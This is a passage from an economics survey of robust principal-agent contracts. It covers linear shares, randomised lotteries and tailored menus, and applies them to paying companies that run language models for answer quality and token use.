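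The shortcut fails when the principal sees a separate signal for each of several tasks, because mixing one lowest and one highest result can no longer produce every average. In Zuo's model of this case, the agent chooses how much effort to put into each task, and the principal knows the cost of every combination of efforts and the average signals it produces. Zuo proves that linear contracts still have the best guarantee.

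Suppose an agent works on two tasks, and efforts a₁ and a₂ cost the agent (a₁² + a₂²)/2. Each task has a signal that equals effort on average. The principal values a unit of effort at 3 on the first task and 1 on the second. She should pay 1.5 per unit of the first signal and 0.5 per unit of the second, which earns her 2.5 however noisy the signals are.

For any contract w, Zuo calculates the most the agent could earn from each level of effort across all distributions with the right averages. The proof then picks the effort a* for which this amount exceeds the cost by the most. Some affine contract pays at least as much as w for every signal, makes a* the agent's best choice, and pays the most that w could pay for a*. If a* produces only signals for which the two contracts pay the same, the agent would also choose a* under w and earn the same pay. Since the affine contract earns the principal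 the same amount under every distribution, w cannot have a better guarantee. The last step replaces the affine contract with a linear one that induces a* without paying more.

An agent that can combine actions has too many options to list, since ten actions already make 1,024 combinations. Dütting, Ezra and colleagues (2021) show in *Combinatorial Contracts* that linear contracts remain max-min optimal when the principal knows only the average reward from each combination. They also prove that finding the best share to pay the agent is NP-hard (no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time), even if each action adds less to the chance of success the more the agent is already doing. However, they give a method for getting as close to the best share as the principal likes.

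According to *Multi-Agent Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra and colleagues, 2022), the same result holds for a team if the principal knows the average reward from each set of members who work. But shares can become very expensive in teams. In one of the paper's examples, a project is worth 1 if it succeeds, and it succeeds with probability 0.5 if one person works and 0.75 if two do. Working costs each person 0.25. The second person to work adds only 0.25 to the chance of success, so for both to work, each would need the entire value of the project. The principal should instead offer one person half the value and keep 0.25 on average.

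Zuo makes a stronger claim about teams whose members do not know the odds either. If every member is essential and at least one member's contract is not affine, no combination of positive efforts is an equilibrium under every distribution with the right averages. Zuo takes this to mean that uncertainty drives such agents towards zero effort. The theorem seems to show less than that, because it only rules out efforts that would suit all possible odds. Members could still settle on efforts that suit the odds they actually face.

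Knowing averages does not lead to linear pay in every model. In Carroll and Meng's model, it leads to a threshold contract. The agent there sees the shock to output before choosing its effort, whereas agents in the models above choose their effort before the shock is revealed.

### Contracts with organisations

A client who hires a consulting firm usually signs a contract with a manager, who then decides how to pay the person doing the work. Walton and Carroll (2022), in *A General Framework for Robust Contracting Models*, asked when linear contracts remain optimal whatever happens inside the other organisation. They call the other side the counterparty and describe it only by how it might react. For each contract w, Φ(w) is the set of output distributions that the principal thinks could result from offering w. Her guarantee is

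V(w) = inf E[y − w(y)], taken over every distribution in Φ(w).

Formally, richness means that whenever F is in Φ(w), so is every F′ that has the same average output and pays the counterparty at least as much on average under w. Suppose a contract pays a bonus only for an output of 100. If the principal thinks the counterparty might produce 60 with probability 10 per cent and otherwise nothing, she must also allow for an output of 100 with probability 6 per cent and otherwise nothing. The average output is 6 in both cases, but only an output of 100 earns the bonus.

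Richness describes the reactions to one contract at a time, so it cannot be used to compare contracts. Walton and Carroll add a condition called responsiveness. Let F be a distribution outside Φ(w), and let w′ be another contract that pays at least as much as w on average for every distribution in Φ(w), but no more than w for F. Then F must be outside Φ(w′) too. In other words, making the counterparty's other choices more rewarding does not lead it to switch to F.

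When both conditions hold, for every contract w, some linear contract guarantees the principal at least as much. Richness means she must plan for the highest average payment possible at each level of average output. Under any contract, that payment is largest as a fraction of output when average output is lowest, so her worst case is the lowest output the counterparty might produce. The linear contract is the straight line from zero through that worst case. Compared with w, it pays at least as much for higher outputs and no more for lower ones. Responsiveness then implies that output cannot fall below the old worst case. Since the principal keeps the same fraction of output at every output level, her guarantee cannot fall either.

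Walton and Carroll also prove a partial converse, which assumes a slightly stronger form of richness. If responsiveness fails for a pair of contracts that are not obviously bad, then for some way of valuing the counterparty's results, a nonlinear contract beats every linear one.

They apply these conditions to a principal who pays a supervisor, who then pays the agent. Both payments depend only on output. A linear contract is optimal for the principal if the supervisor knows everything the agent can do. It is also optimal if the supervisor may know more than the principal but still plans for the worst case over unknown actions. In the running example, their formulas give the following results.

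| Arrangement | Best share of output to pay | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| The principal pays the agent directly | 50% | 16 |
| She pays a supervisor who knows all the agent's actions | 57% | 6.2 |
| She pays a supervisor who may not know them all | 63% | 3.2 |

With the less informed supervisor, the guarantee is (∛64 − ∛16)³, with cube roots in place of the square roots in Carroll's formula. The principal is guaranteed much less, even though it pays out more.

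A supervisor and agent cannot be treated as one agent with higher costs, because an unknown action can make the known one more expensive for the supervisor to obtain. To adapt an example from Walton and Carroll, suppose that work costs the agent 16 and always produces 80, and that the principal pays the supervisor half of output. The agent also has an unknown action that is free and produces 80 with probability 40 per cent. If the principal paid the agent directly, the agent would work, since working would net it 24 and the free action 16. But the supervisor would have to pay the agent 26.7 for each success to get it to work, which would leave the supervisor with 13.3. If the supervisor pays nothing and accepts the free action, it gets 16 on average.

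Linear contracts can fail to be optimal if the supervisor knows exactly as much as the principal. In Walton and Carroll's example, the agent can produce 75 at a cost of 32 or 105 at a cost of 50. The principal's best linear contract pays two thirds of output and guarantees her 5. Under this contract, a supervisor who wants the best guarantee will base the agent's pay on the lower-cost action. If the principal instead still pays 70 for an output of 105 but nothing for any other output, the supervisor has to aim for 105 and passes on about 85 per cent of the payment to the agent, up from 80 per cent. The stronger incentive raises the principal's guarantee to about 5.42. She could also steer the supervisor toward 105 with a linear contract, but she would have to pay over 79 per cent of output and would be left with less than 4.9.

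This exception looks fragile because it requires the principal to be certain that the supervisor knows of no actions that she doesn't. If the supervisor might know even one more action, and that action could be anything, the linear result holds again. Walton and Carroll acknowledge other weaknesses in their models of hierarchies. Limited liability is a less natural assumption for firms, which may be able to accept losses that an individual could not, and two of the models assume that supervisors actually plan for the worst.

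### Not knowing what the agent believes

Apart from Zuo's theorem about teams, these results all assume that the agent knows how likely each outcome of its actions is. If a consultant wrongly believes that work produces only 20 on average, they will expect half of output to pay them 10 for an effort of 16. The consultant will idle, and the client's guarantee of 16 will fail.

Economists have studied unknown beliefs mainly in auctions and other mechanisms that ask people to report what they know. Suppose each bidder's value in the earlier auction with a bet on matching reports is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The seller earns 0.58, the average of the higher of the two values, if the bidders share her view of the odds of a match, and nothing if they think a match is less likely than she does.

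In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the other bidder's bid. Bidding one's true value is best whatever the other bidder does, so neither bidder needs to form beliefs about the other. The seller earns 0.42 on average whatever the bidders believe about each other, which is 0.16 less than she could have earned if her original model was right.

Carroll credits Bergemann and Morris (2005) and Chung and Ely (2007) with starting the study of mechanisms for unknown beliefs, including beliefs about other people's beliefs. Bergemann and Morris asked which rules a designer can carry out no matter what the participants believe. They found that, in a broad class of problems, these are the rules under which everyone would still report honestly after learning everyone else's type. Chung and Ely considered a seller who wants to maximize her worst-case revenue over all possible beliefs.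 Under a condition on the distribution of values, she can do no better than an auction in which each bidder does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others report.

These results restrict how a mechanism uses reports, but they do not determine how pay should vary with output. A contract based on output alone uses no reports. It avoids one kind of dependence on beliefs but still relies on the agent to judge its own prospects correctly.

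### Learning from repeated contracts

A principal who hires many agents could try different contracts and keep the one that works best, without having to describe the possible types. Computer scientists measure this approach by its regret, which is the total amount she loses over all rounds compared with using the best contract from the start. A related measure, sample complexity, is the number of rounds she needs to find a contract within a small distance ε of the best one.

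The difficulty is that the number of contracts grows exponentially with the number of possible outputs. With ten payment levels per output, there are 1,000 contracts for three outputs and ten billion for ten. In *The Sample Complexity of Online Contract Design* (2022), Zhu and colleagues prove that she cannot avoid this growth in general. With m possible outputs and n rounds, regret in the hardest cases is at least on the order of n^(1 − 1/(m + 2)), so the average loss per round shrinks no faster than n^(−1/(m + 2)). Ignoring constant factors, and with payments between 0 and 1, reducing that loss to 0.1 takes about 100,000 rounds with three outputs and a trillion with ten.

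If the principal looks only for the best share of output, her regret over n rounds grows like n^(2/3), regardless of how many outputs there are. By the same rough calculation, she needs about 1,000 rounds. A principal can therefore learn which linear contract to use, which is a separate argument for linear contracts. But a nonlinear contract may earn her more than the best linear one.

Other papers avoid the exponential growth by assuming more about the agent. *Learning Optimal Contracts* (2023) observes that in the hardest cases in the earlier proof, the number of actions is exponential in the number of outputs. When the number of actions is fixed, its algorithm finds a near-optimal contract in a number of rounds that grows only polynomially with the number of outputs. *Harnessing the Continuous Structure* (2024) instead assumes that agents are identical and that their response increases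 continuously with the share they are paid, which makes the number of rounds polynomial in 1/ε. Both assumptions are reasonable for a familiar job, but a principal who cannot say what the agent might do has little basis for either.

Past results under one contract also may not improve the client's guarantee under another. Suppose she has paid the same consultant half of output a thousand times and has received 64 on average. She can conclude that the consultant prefers work to any free action, so no free action produces more than 32. If she cut the share to 40 per cent, work would net the consultant 9.6, and the consultant would prefer a free action that produced slightly more than 24. She cannot rule out such an action from her records, because under the half share it would have netted about 12 and the consultant would have ignored it. Her guarantee at 40 per cent is therefore 14.4, the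 same as before the first job.

Her records are more useful if she raises the share. An agent with the same options never produces less on average when it receives a larger share of output, so she can still count on an average of 64. To learn what happens under lower shares, she would have to try them and bear any losses. Even then, her results would apply only while the agent's options and beliefs stayed the same.

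The table sets out what each kind of knowledge implies for the contract.

| What the principal knows | What she does not know | Best contract | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some of the agent's actions | Any other actions | A share of output that allows for unknown actions | Linear |
| Some actions, and a convex floor on cost that depends on several observables | Any other actions above the floor | A weighted sum of the observables plus a constant | Affine in the observables, possibly nonlinear in output |
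| The cost and average output of every action | The odds around each average | The best share for those costs and averages | Linear |
| The cost of effort and its average signal on each task | The distribution of the signals | A separate rate for each task | Linear |
| The cost of effort, and the average and worst shock to output, which the agent sees first | The rest of the shock's distribution | Nothing up to a threshold, then a fixed rate | Neither |
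| Some actions of an agent whose supervisor may know more than she does | The other actions and the supervisor's knowledge | A larger share than she would pay the agent directly | Linear |
| Some actions of an agent whose supervisor knows exactly what she does | The other actions | Sometimes a payment for one particular output | Can be neither |
| How bidders' values are distributed | What bidders believe about each other | Under a condition on values, an auction in which honesty is always best | Neither |
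| Only the results of contracts she has tried | The agent's actions, costs and odds | Whatever performs best among the contracts she can afford to try | Depends on which contracts she tries |

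## The case for randomised and tailored contracts

A client who offers every consultant half of output overpays those who have a productive action that costs them nothing. She might do better by tailoring the contract to the agent, or by choosing it at random so that no single type of agent would leave her with the minimum payoff under every contract she might draw.

### Fitting the contract to the agent

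Carroll's Proposition 1 states that if the best fixed share is above zero, a principal who could inspect the agent's technology before writing the contract could always beat that share's guarantee. The proof considers the agent's choice under the best fixed share, which is one half in the running example. The agent could always work, so its chosen action must net it at least 16. If that action costs it 8 or more, its average pay is at least 24, and the principal keeps the same amount. If the action costs less than 8, she can write a new contract based on that action, which earns her (√E[y] − √c)², as in the original problem. An action that costs c must produce at least 32 + 2c on average to attract the agent under the half share, so the new contract earns her at least 16.8. In both cases she earns more than the 16 that the half share guarantees.

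The principal usually can't inspect the agent's technology, but the agent knows it. She could offer a menu of ordinary contracts and hope that an agent with a good free action picks one that costs her less, but by Carroll's Theorem 4 this would not raise her guarantee.

To see why, let w₀ be the contract that the agent would pick from the menu if it had only the known actions. If it also has an extra action that it would prefer to the known ones under w₀, it will take that action under the menu too, because no contract on the menu makes the known actions worth more to it than w₀ does. It could still pick w₀, so the contract it picks must pay it at least as much for the extra action as w₀ would. The principal therefore gets the same output as under w₀ alone and pays no less. Since this is true of any harmful extra action, she could drop the rest of the menu without lowering her guarantee.

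The two results are compatible because a principal who offers a menu has to pay the agent for what the agent reveals. An agent with a free action that produces 32 can get 16 from the half share, so if the half share is on the menu, that agent will refuse any contract that pays it less. A principal who already knew about the action would not have to offer the half share.

### Tossing a coin

Kambhampati (2022) proves in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* that the principal can raise her guarantee by tossing a coin to choose between the best fixed share and a slightly lower one. This again requires the best fixed share to be above zero.

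Suppose she tosses a coin to choose between a 50 per cent share and a 40 per cent share. Used alone, these shares guarantee her 16 and 14.4 respectively. The worst agent for the 40 per cent share has a free action that produces 24. Under the 50 per cent share, that agent would rather work, and she gets 32. The worst agent for the 50 per cent share has a free action that produces 32. It takes the same action under the 40 per cent share, which leaves her 19.2 instead of 14.4. An agent with both free actions would always take the more productive one, so the worst agent for the coin toss is the one that produces 32 for free. The coin toss therefore guarantees her the average of 16 and 19.2, which is 17.6.

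The shares need not be close together. By the same reasoning, a coin toss between 50 and 30 per cent guarantees her 19.2.

### The best lottery

Peng and Tang (2024), in *Optimal Robust Contract Design*, worked out the best lottery over all possible contracts. Another group reached the same answer independently, and the two combined their work as Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*. The lottery draws a share of output between zero and some maximum α*. If U(α) is the most that the agent can net from the known actions under a share of α, then α* is the share that maximises

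U(α)/(−ln(1 − α)),

and the value of this expression at α* is the principal's guarantee. The chance of drawing a share of α or less is ln(1 − α)/ln(1 − α*).

In the running example, U(α) is 64α − 16 for any share above a quarter. The highest share in the lottery is about 62 per cent, the average share is 36 per cent, and the guarantee is 24.5, about 50 per cent more than under the best fixed share.

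The formula holds because two factors of 1 − α cancel. Let e(α) be the agent's average output under a share of α. If the share rises slightly, the agent's net payoff rises by e(α) times the increase. An agent that gets no share nets at most zero, so its net payoff at α* is at most the area under the curve e(α) from 0 to α*. The agent could net 23.5 by working for a share of α*, which is 62 per cent, so the area is at least 23.5, even though output at each share depends on the agent's technology. The principal keeps (1 − α)e(α), and the lottery draws each share with a probability density proportional to 1/(1 − α). The factors of 1 − α cancel, so her expected payoff is the area divided by −ln(1 − α*), or 0.96, which gives at least 24.5.

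No lottery can guarantee the principal more than 24.5, because Kambhampati and colleagues prove that with one particular technology, no contract, linear or not, earns her more. This technology includes a free action that produces 24.5, work, and a continuous range of actions in between, such as one that produces 48.9 at a cost of 7.5. Under any share up to 62 per cent, the agent picks an action that leaves the principal exactly 24.5.

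If she could inspect the technology and learn everything the agent can do, her guarantee would still be 24.5, the same as with the lottery. Even a fitted contract earns only 24.5 from the agent just described. From any other agent, the lottery earns at least 24.5 on average, so at least one of the shares in it must earn that much, and she could choose that share after inspecting the technology.

Carroll left open whether menus might help once the principal could randomise. Kambhampati and colleagues show that they do not. Whatever the agent picks from a menu, it ends up with some contract, and no contract earns the principal more than 24.5 from the worst agent.

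The principal may do better by randomising over several contracts, but they can all be linear. Kambhampati and colleagues show that she can replace every contract in a finite lottery with a linear one, keeping the probabilities the same, without lowering her guarantee. Carroll's method of drawing a straight line does not carry over directly, because an action that harms her under one contract is also available to the agent when the lottery selects another. Changing one contract can therefore affect what the agent does under the rest. The proof begins with a contract whose harmful action would not tempt the agent under any other contract, and makes that one linear. It then does the same for contracts whose harmful actions would tempt the agent only under other contracts that are already linear. Some contract always qualifies, because the temptations need never form a cycle.

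The table compares these options in the running example.

| Contract | Principal's payoff if work and idle are the only actions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Share of 50% | 32 | 16 |
| Share of 40% | 38.4 | 14.4 |
| Coin toss between 50% and 40% | 35.2 | 17.6 |
| Coin toss between 50% and 30% | 38.4 | 19.2 |
| Best lottery | 24.5 | 24.5 |

The best lottery has the highest guarantee but earns the least if the agent has no unknown actions, because about 30 per cent of the time it draws a share below a quarter, which is too little to make the agent work. The coin toss between 50 and 30 per cent is probably the stronger practical argument for randomising, because in both columns it is better than the half share and at least as good as the other fixed share.

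How much the best lottery adds depends on the cost of work. If work cost 4 instead of 16, the lottery would raise the guarantee from 36 to 42.7. If work cost 48, it would raise the guarantee from 1.1 to 4.3. Kambhampati and colleagues prove that the ratio of the guarantee with the lottery to the guarantee without it grows without limit as the cost of work approaches the value of what it produces, although there is then hardly any surplus left to share.

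The agent can also gain from the lottery. In one of their examples (with the numbers scaled up to match the running example), the principal also knows of a free action that produces 20. The best single contract guarantees the principal 20 and pays the agent next to nothing. The lottery still guarantees the principal 24.5, and it almost always gives the agent a positive share. If the known free action produced 24.5 or more, the principal would gain nothing by randomising.

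Kambhampati notes that without limited liability, no lottery could beat selling the project to the agent. However, Kambhampati proves that the gain from randomising persists for a wide range of attitudes to risk, not just when the agent is risk-neutral.

### Does the agent's technology depend on the draw?

Peng and Tang state the order of events these results assume. The principal first commits to a lottery over contracts. An adversary, who knows the lottery but not its result, then chooses the agent's technology. Finally, the principal draws a contract, and the agent sees it and chooses an action. If the adversary could see the drawn contract before choosing, it would pick the worst technology for that contract, and randomising would not help the principal.

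The adversary is only a device for finding the worst case, so the question is what the principal should believe. Kambhampati connects this question to a 1961 dispute between Daniel Ellsberg and Howard Raiffa. Suppose an urn contains red and black balls in unknown proportions, and you win a prize for naming the colour of the next ball drawn. Many people dislike this bet because they don't know the odds. Raiffa's answer was to toss a coin to choose the colour, which gives an even chance of winning whatever is in the urn. But this doesn't reassure someone who suspects that the contents of the urn will change after the toss. Kambhampati cites Saito, who later argued that such an attitude can be reasonable.

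Raiffa's argument seems stronger in most hiring because, as Kambhampati and colleagues point out, a lottery held just before the agent receives its contract should not affect what the agent can do. The exception is an agent that looks for new methods after it learns its pay. A consultant who receives 60 per cent of output has more reason to search than one who receives 10 per cent. The agent's technology then depends on the result of the lottery, so the guarantee of 24.5 no longer follows.

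The agent must also see the result of the draw before it acts. Otherwise a risk-neutral agent would treat the lottery as its average, a fixed share of 36 per cent, which guarantees only 12.4.

Kambhampati and colleagues give two reasons why a randomised contract can work even if nobody can verify the draw. First, the agent sees the contract it actually receives, so it doesn't need to know that there was a lottery. Second, every share in the lottery earns the principal the same amount against the worst technology, so she has no reason to draw 60 per cent and claim to have drawn 20.

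That deals with the agent's side of the problem but is less convincing about the principal, who is indifferent between the shares only if she expects that one technology. If she draws 20 per cent, that contract guarantees her nothing by itself, so by her own criterion she should discard it and offer half. To benefit from the lottery, she has to judge it as a whole before the draw and then stick to the result. This is easier for a firm that hires hundreds of consultants than for a client who hires one consultant once, because the firm's average payoff will be close to the expected one.

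### How much a linear contract can lose

A principal who can assign probabilities to the agent's possible types may have a different complaint about linear contracts, that they make poor use of what she knows. The extreme case is a principal who is certain of the type. In an example from *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*, the agent can produce 1 for free or 3 at a cost of 4/3. If the principal pays 4/3 for an output of 3 and nothing for an output of 1, she keeps 5/3. A linear contract also rewards the agent for producing 1, so she must offer at least two thirds of the output to get 3. She then keeps only 1, the same as if she paid nothing.

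The loss can grow with the number of actions. The next table uses one version of an example from *Bayesian Analysis of Linear Contracts* (Alon, Dütting and colleagues, 2022). Each action produces its output with certainty, and the agent can also do nothing at zero cost.

| Output | Cost to the agent | Surplus | Smallest share that induces the action | What the principal then keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
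| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 25% | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 75% | 1 |
| 8 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 87.5% | 1 |
| 16 | 13 | 3 | 93.75% | 1 |

The best linear contract earns 1.5, while a contract that pays 13 for an output of 16 and nothing otherwise earns 3. Each action added to the example doubles the highest output and raises the best possible payoff by 0.5, but the best linear contract never earns more than 1.5.

The ratio between the best contract and the best linear one can't exceed the number of actions, and *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* proves that the range of outputs limits it too. If the actions are grouped by average output, from 1 to 2, from 2 to 4, from 4 to 8 and so on, the ratio is at most twice the number of groups that contain an action. If they are grouped by cost in the same way, it is at most four times the number of such groups. Linear contracts therefore do very badly only when there are many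 actions and a huge spread in both outputs and costs. For the ratio to reach ten in the example above, the agent would need 28 productive actions, and the highest output would be over 100 million times the lowest.

These limits hold even when the comparison is with the entire surplus rather than the best contract. The number of possible outputs does not limit the ratio, which can be arbitrarily large with only three outputs. The same paper shows that, with n actions, the best contract can earn the principal n − 1 times as much as the best contract that never pays less for a better result. A principal who uses only contracts of that kind may therefore lose almost as much as one who pays a fixed share.

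### When a prior favours linear contracts

Principals are rarely certain of the agent's type, and this uncertainty can strengthen the case for linear contracts. In the model of Alon and colleagues, the principal knows how much effort each action takes and what it produces, but has only a prior over the agent's cost per unit of effort.

Suppose one agent's effort costs half as much as another's. If the principal gives the low-cost agent half of the output, it makes the same choice as the high-cost agent would if it kept all the output. By making that choice, the high-cost agent would create as much surplus as it could. The principal keeps the other half of the low-cost agent's output, which is at least half of that surplus. Her earnings from low-cost agents can therefore make up for what she fails to earn from high-cost ones. The argument fails if nearly all the surplus comes from agents close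 to the lowest possible cost, because no agents have costs half as high as theirs.

The theorem holds for any share α. Let a fraction q of agents have costs below c_q, and let η be the fraction of the total surplus that comes from agents with costs above c_q/α. Then a contract with share α earns the principal at least a fraction (1 − α)ηq of the total surplus.

Alon and colleagues show that, under a prior where costs start at zero and higher costs are never more likely than lower ones, some linear contract earns at least a quarter of the total surplus. If the lowest cost is above zero, the guaranteed share is one ninth, provided that agents with more than three times the lowest cost account for at least two thirds of the surplus. These fractions are small, but usually no contract can capture the whole surplus. Alon and colleagues advise against taking the constants literally and stress that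 the fractions do not shrink as the number of actions grows, whereas they can when the type is certain.

The result is much stronger for a uniform prior. Suppose that in the running example the cost of work is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 64. If the principal pays half of output, the agent works when its cost is below 32, and she earns 16 on average out of a total surplus of 32. No other contract or menu, even a randomised one, would earn her more. When costs are uniform from zero, the half share is optimal for any set of actions, provided that the agents with the highest costs are not worth motivating. This half share comes from the prior, and it is a coincidence that Carroll's formula gives the same share for work that costs 16.

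A wide prior does not by itself ensure that linear contracts perform well. If costs range from 1 to 100 but only agents with costs very close to 1 can do anything worthwhile, the principal effectively knows the type, and linear contracts can again lose a factor that grows with the number of actions. Linear contracts can also perform badly when agents differ in both their costs and their odds of success. Alon and colleagues cite a result by Castiglioni and others showing that the contracts can then lose a factor at least proportional to the number of types, even if each agent has only two actions. A prior over skill therefore supports linear contracts much better than a prior over what the agent can produce.

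### What menus add, and what they cost

If the principal has a prior over the agent's type, they can earn more from a menu of contracts than from any single contract. Suppose there are three equally likely types. Type A can produce exactly 60 at a cost of 30, and type B can produce exactly 100 at a cost of 30. Type C can produce 60 or 100 with equal probability at a cost of 10. Each type can also do nothing at no cost.

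The best share is 30 per cent, which earns the principal 42 on average because type A refuses to work for 18. A contract that pays 30 for either output gets all three types to work and earns her 50. She does better still with a menu that lets the agent choose, before starting, whether to be paid 30 for an output of exactly 60 or of exactly 100. Types A and B choose the output they can deliver and still earn 30. Type C has to guess its output, so it earns only 15 on average, and the principal's average payoff rises to 55.

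All of the gain comes from type C. The principal earns 30 from type A with or without the menu, so the menu would add nothing if she judged contracts by the worst of the three types. Menus help a principal who averages over types, which is consistent with Carroll's finding that they don't help one who plans for the worst.

Good menus can be hard to find and awkward to use. Alon and colleagues show that the best menu may need a number of contracts proportional to the number of types, and that it can earn the principal less when she hires from a pool of agents with lower costs. If agents differ only in the cost of a unit of effort and the number of actions is fixed, an algorithm can find the best non-randomised menu in polynomial time. Alon and colleagues cite work by Guruganesh and others showing that the problem is NP-hard when agents differ in more than one way, even with a fixed number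 of actions. Randomised menus can earn more and, as Castiglioni and others showed, are easier to compute. Choosing one contract for each type is a combinatorial problem, but probabilities can vary continuously, and finding the best ones reduces to a linear program.

The main objection to tailored contracts is that they depend on the prior. Suppose that type C also has a free action, missing from the principal's list, that produces 60 with probability 17 per cent and otherwise nothing. Under the menu, type C nets 5 by working and 5.1 from the free action, so it stops working and the principal's payoff from type C falls from 65 to 5.1. Under the single contract that pays 30 for either output, type C also receives the 15 that the menu saved, so it nets 20 by working and ignores the free action. Under a half share, type C nets 30 by working, so the principal would keep at least 30 whatever free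 actions type C had.

The objection doesn't apply to lotteries over shares. They require no prior, and the principal only has to know at least one productive thing the agent can do, as with Carroll's fixed share.

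## What counts as a reward for an AI system

In every contract so far, the reward has been money, which the agent wants and the principal gives up. Rewarding an AI agent may mean one of three things: a customer pays a company that runs a model, a developer trains a model to raise a numerical score, or a user lets an AI system use some tools and not others.

The argument for a fixed share applies more fully to some of these cases than to others. It rests on three points: extra options never hurt the agent, the principal gains in proportion to the agent's pay, and the agent could use some unknown action to exploit any departure from a fixed share.

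### Money paid to a company

Suppose the client stops hiring consultants and buys answers from a company that runs language models. The company is now the agent. It pays for the computers, decides which model answers each request and keeps the profit. The client sees the answer but not which model produced it.

Such companies usually charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, point out that this gives the company a reason to secretly use a smaller model, which costs less to run but brings in the same revenue for an answer of the same length. A hospital that buys summaries of medical notes may blame a poor summary on chance, because the quality of a model's output varies anyway. Charging by the token also rewards a company for making answers longer than necessary.

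Saig and colleagues propose paying for quality instead. Their customer knows from past data how often each model gets each quality score. She doesn't know what the models cost to run, but she knows an upper limit b on how much more the best one costs than the cheapest. A contract is cost-robust if it makes the company choose the best model for any costs within that limit.

For example, suppose a large model writes code that passes its tests 60 per cent of the time, a small model passes 50 per cent of the time, and the large one costs at most 1 cent more per answer. If the customer pays 10 cents for each pass and nothing for a failure, using the large model brings the company an extra 0.1 × 10 = 1 cent per answer on average, which covers the extra cost. The customer then pays an average of 6 cents per answer. If the small model passed only 40 per cent of the time, 5 cents per pass would be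 enough, and she would pay an average of 3 cents per answer.

Saig and colleagues prove that the best cost-robust contract is always a rescaled statistical test of whether the best model produced the answer. Let TP be the probability that the best model passes the test, and FP the highest probability that any other model does. The test with the smallest ratio FP/TP gives the lowest average payment that works, b/(1 − FP/TP), which in the example is 1/(1 − 0.5/0.6) = 6 cents. A customer who wants to limit her largest single payment should instead choose the test with the smallest total error, FP + (1 − TP).

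They calculated such contracts for three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and CodeLlama models. Not knowing the costs raised the payment by 14.9 per cent for a set of 974 entry-level programming problems and by 14.7 per cent for a harder set of 164. The easier problems required higher payments because the models' pass rates were closer together. For conversations that GPT-4 scored from 1 to 10, the contract with the lowest average payment paid only for the highest-quality answers. It cost an average of $4.82 per million tokens, with a maximum of $12.20. The contract with the smallest maximum payment never paid more than $6.63 but cost $5.48 on average. These amounts are rough estimates based on electricity prices.

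The contracts protect the customer against unknown costs, but not against models she doesn't know the company has. Suppose a pass is worth 100 cents to her, the large model costs exactly 1 cent per answer and the small one is free. Under the 10-cent bonus, she keeps 54 cents on average. If the company also has a free model that passes 51 per cent of the time, it earns 5.1 cents with that model and 5 cents with the large one, so it switches and she keeps 45.9 cents. If she wanted the best guarantee, she would pay almost nothing and accept the small model, which would leave her nearly 50 cents.

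In this example an answer can only pass or fail, so a bonus for passing is a share of output, and the shape of the contract is not the problem. With ten possible scores, paying only for the best ones would make the contract nonlinear, and a cheap model that occasionally earns a top score could exploit it.

### Choosing a model and a token budget

A company also decides how many tokens a model may use to work out an answer. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, assume that a model's accuracy after x tokens is

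q(x) = M(1 − e^(−kx)),

where M is the highest accuracy it can reach and k is how quickly it gets there. The customer pays a share α of the value of this accuracy, and each token costs the company c, measured in the same units. The company adds tokens until the return on one more, αMk·e^(−kx), falls to c. Let τ = c/(Mk), which is the share below which it would not use any tokens. Accuracy is then M(1 − τ/α), and the customer keeps

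(1 − α) × M(1 − τ/α) = M(1 + τ − α − τ/α).

This is highest when α = √τ. The expression is the same as Carroll's guarantee for a known action that produces M at a cost of c/k, but the match comes from the assumed accuracy curve. Sreenivas and Larson's customer knows every model and its cost, so she has no uncertainty about them to guard against. Sreenivas and Larson also consider only linear contracts and do not show that these are the best.

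When the company can choose between models, a small increase in its share can make accuracy jump. Sreenivas and Larson fitted curves to two Llama models answering mathematics problems, with accuracy limits of 50 and 82 per cent, and set the larger model's cost per token at four times the smaller one's. According to their formulas, the company switches to the larger model when its share reaches about 37 per cent, and accuracy rises from about 47 to 70 per cent. If the company had only the larger model, the best share for the customer to offer would be 23 per cent, but a company with both models would use the smaller one at that share. The customer should therefore pay about 37 per cent, which leaves her about 45 units, compared with 37 units under the best share for the smaller model.

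In a simulation, a learning algorithm that played the company switched to the more capable model at a share of 41 per cent. For another pair of models, even a share of 100 per cent would not have caused a switch. Sreenivas and Larson mostly chose the costs to make a switch happen, so these percentages are illustrations rather than estimates of what customers should pay.

### When checking quality is expensive

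The customer in these models learns the quality of the answer for free. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose a company can either do nothing, at no cost, or do work that costs it 1 and is worth 2 to the customer. She can find out which it did only by paying 1 for an inspection. To get the work done, she has to pay 1 to the company and 1 for the inspection, which leaves her nothing. In Carroll's model, by contrast, the principal sees output for free, so she can always keep part of any surplus.

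An adaptive contract reduces this cost by starting with a cheap signal and inspecting only after some results. Saig, Garbuz and colleagues designed one for a company that can answer questions with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini or GPT-4o. The cheap signal is whether the answer is longer than 250 characters, and inspecting means having a human compare the answer with one by GPT-4. They assume a winning answer is worth $2 to the customer. Under the best contract, the customer pays 3 cents for a long answer without inspecting it, but inspects short answers and pays 47 cents for those that win. The company then uses GPT-4o, and the customer keeps $1.00 on average, 14 per cent more than under the best non-adaptive contract they considered.

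They also studied bug fixes, using the results of two software tests as the cheap signal and eight more tests as the inspection. When tests are cheap, the best contract requires inspecting fixes that passed both of the first two tests. As tests become more expensive, it requires inspecting fixes that failed both instead, and eventually it requires no inspection.

Random inspection seems even cheaper. In the example where inspection costs 1, the customer could inspect only 1 per cent of the time and pay 100 if she finds that the company did the work. The company would still earn 1 on average, while her average inspection cost would fall to 0.01, leaving her 0.99. However rarely she inspects, she could do slightly better by inspecting less often and promising more, so there is no best contract. Saig, Garbuz and colleagues regard such enormous, rare payments as unrealistic. One of their remedies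 requires that the company never earn more after an inspection than it would have without one.

All three points of the fixed-share argument still hold for a company that wants profit, if the customer can easily observe what an answer is worth. Limited liability also keeps its usual meaning, since payments normally go only from customer to company. That assumption is less compelling here than for a consultant, because a large company could pay a deposit or compensate customers for bad answers.

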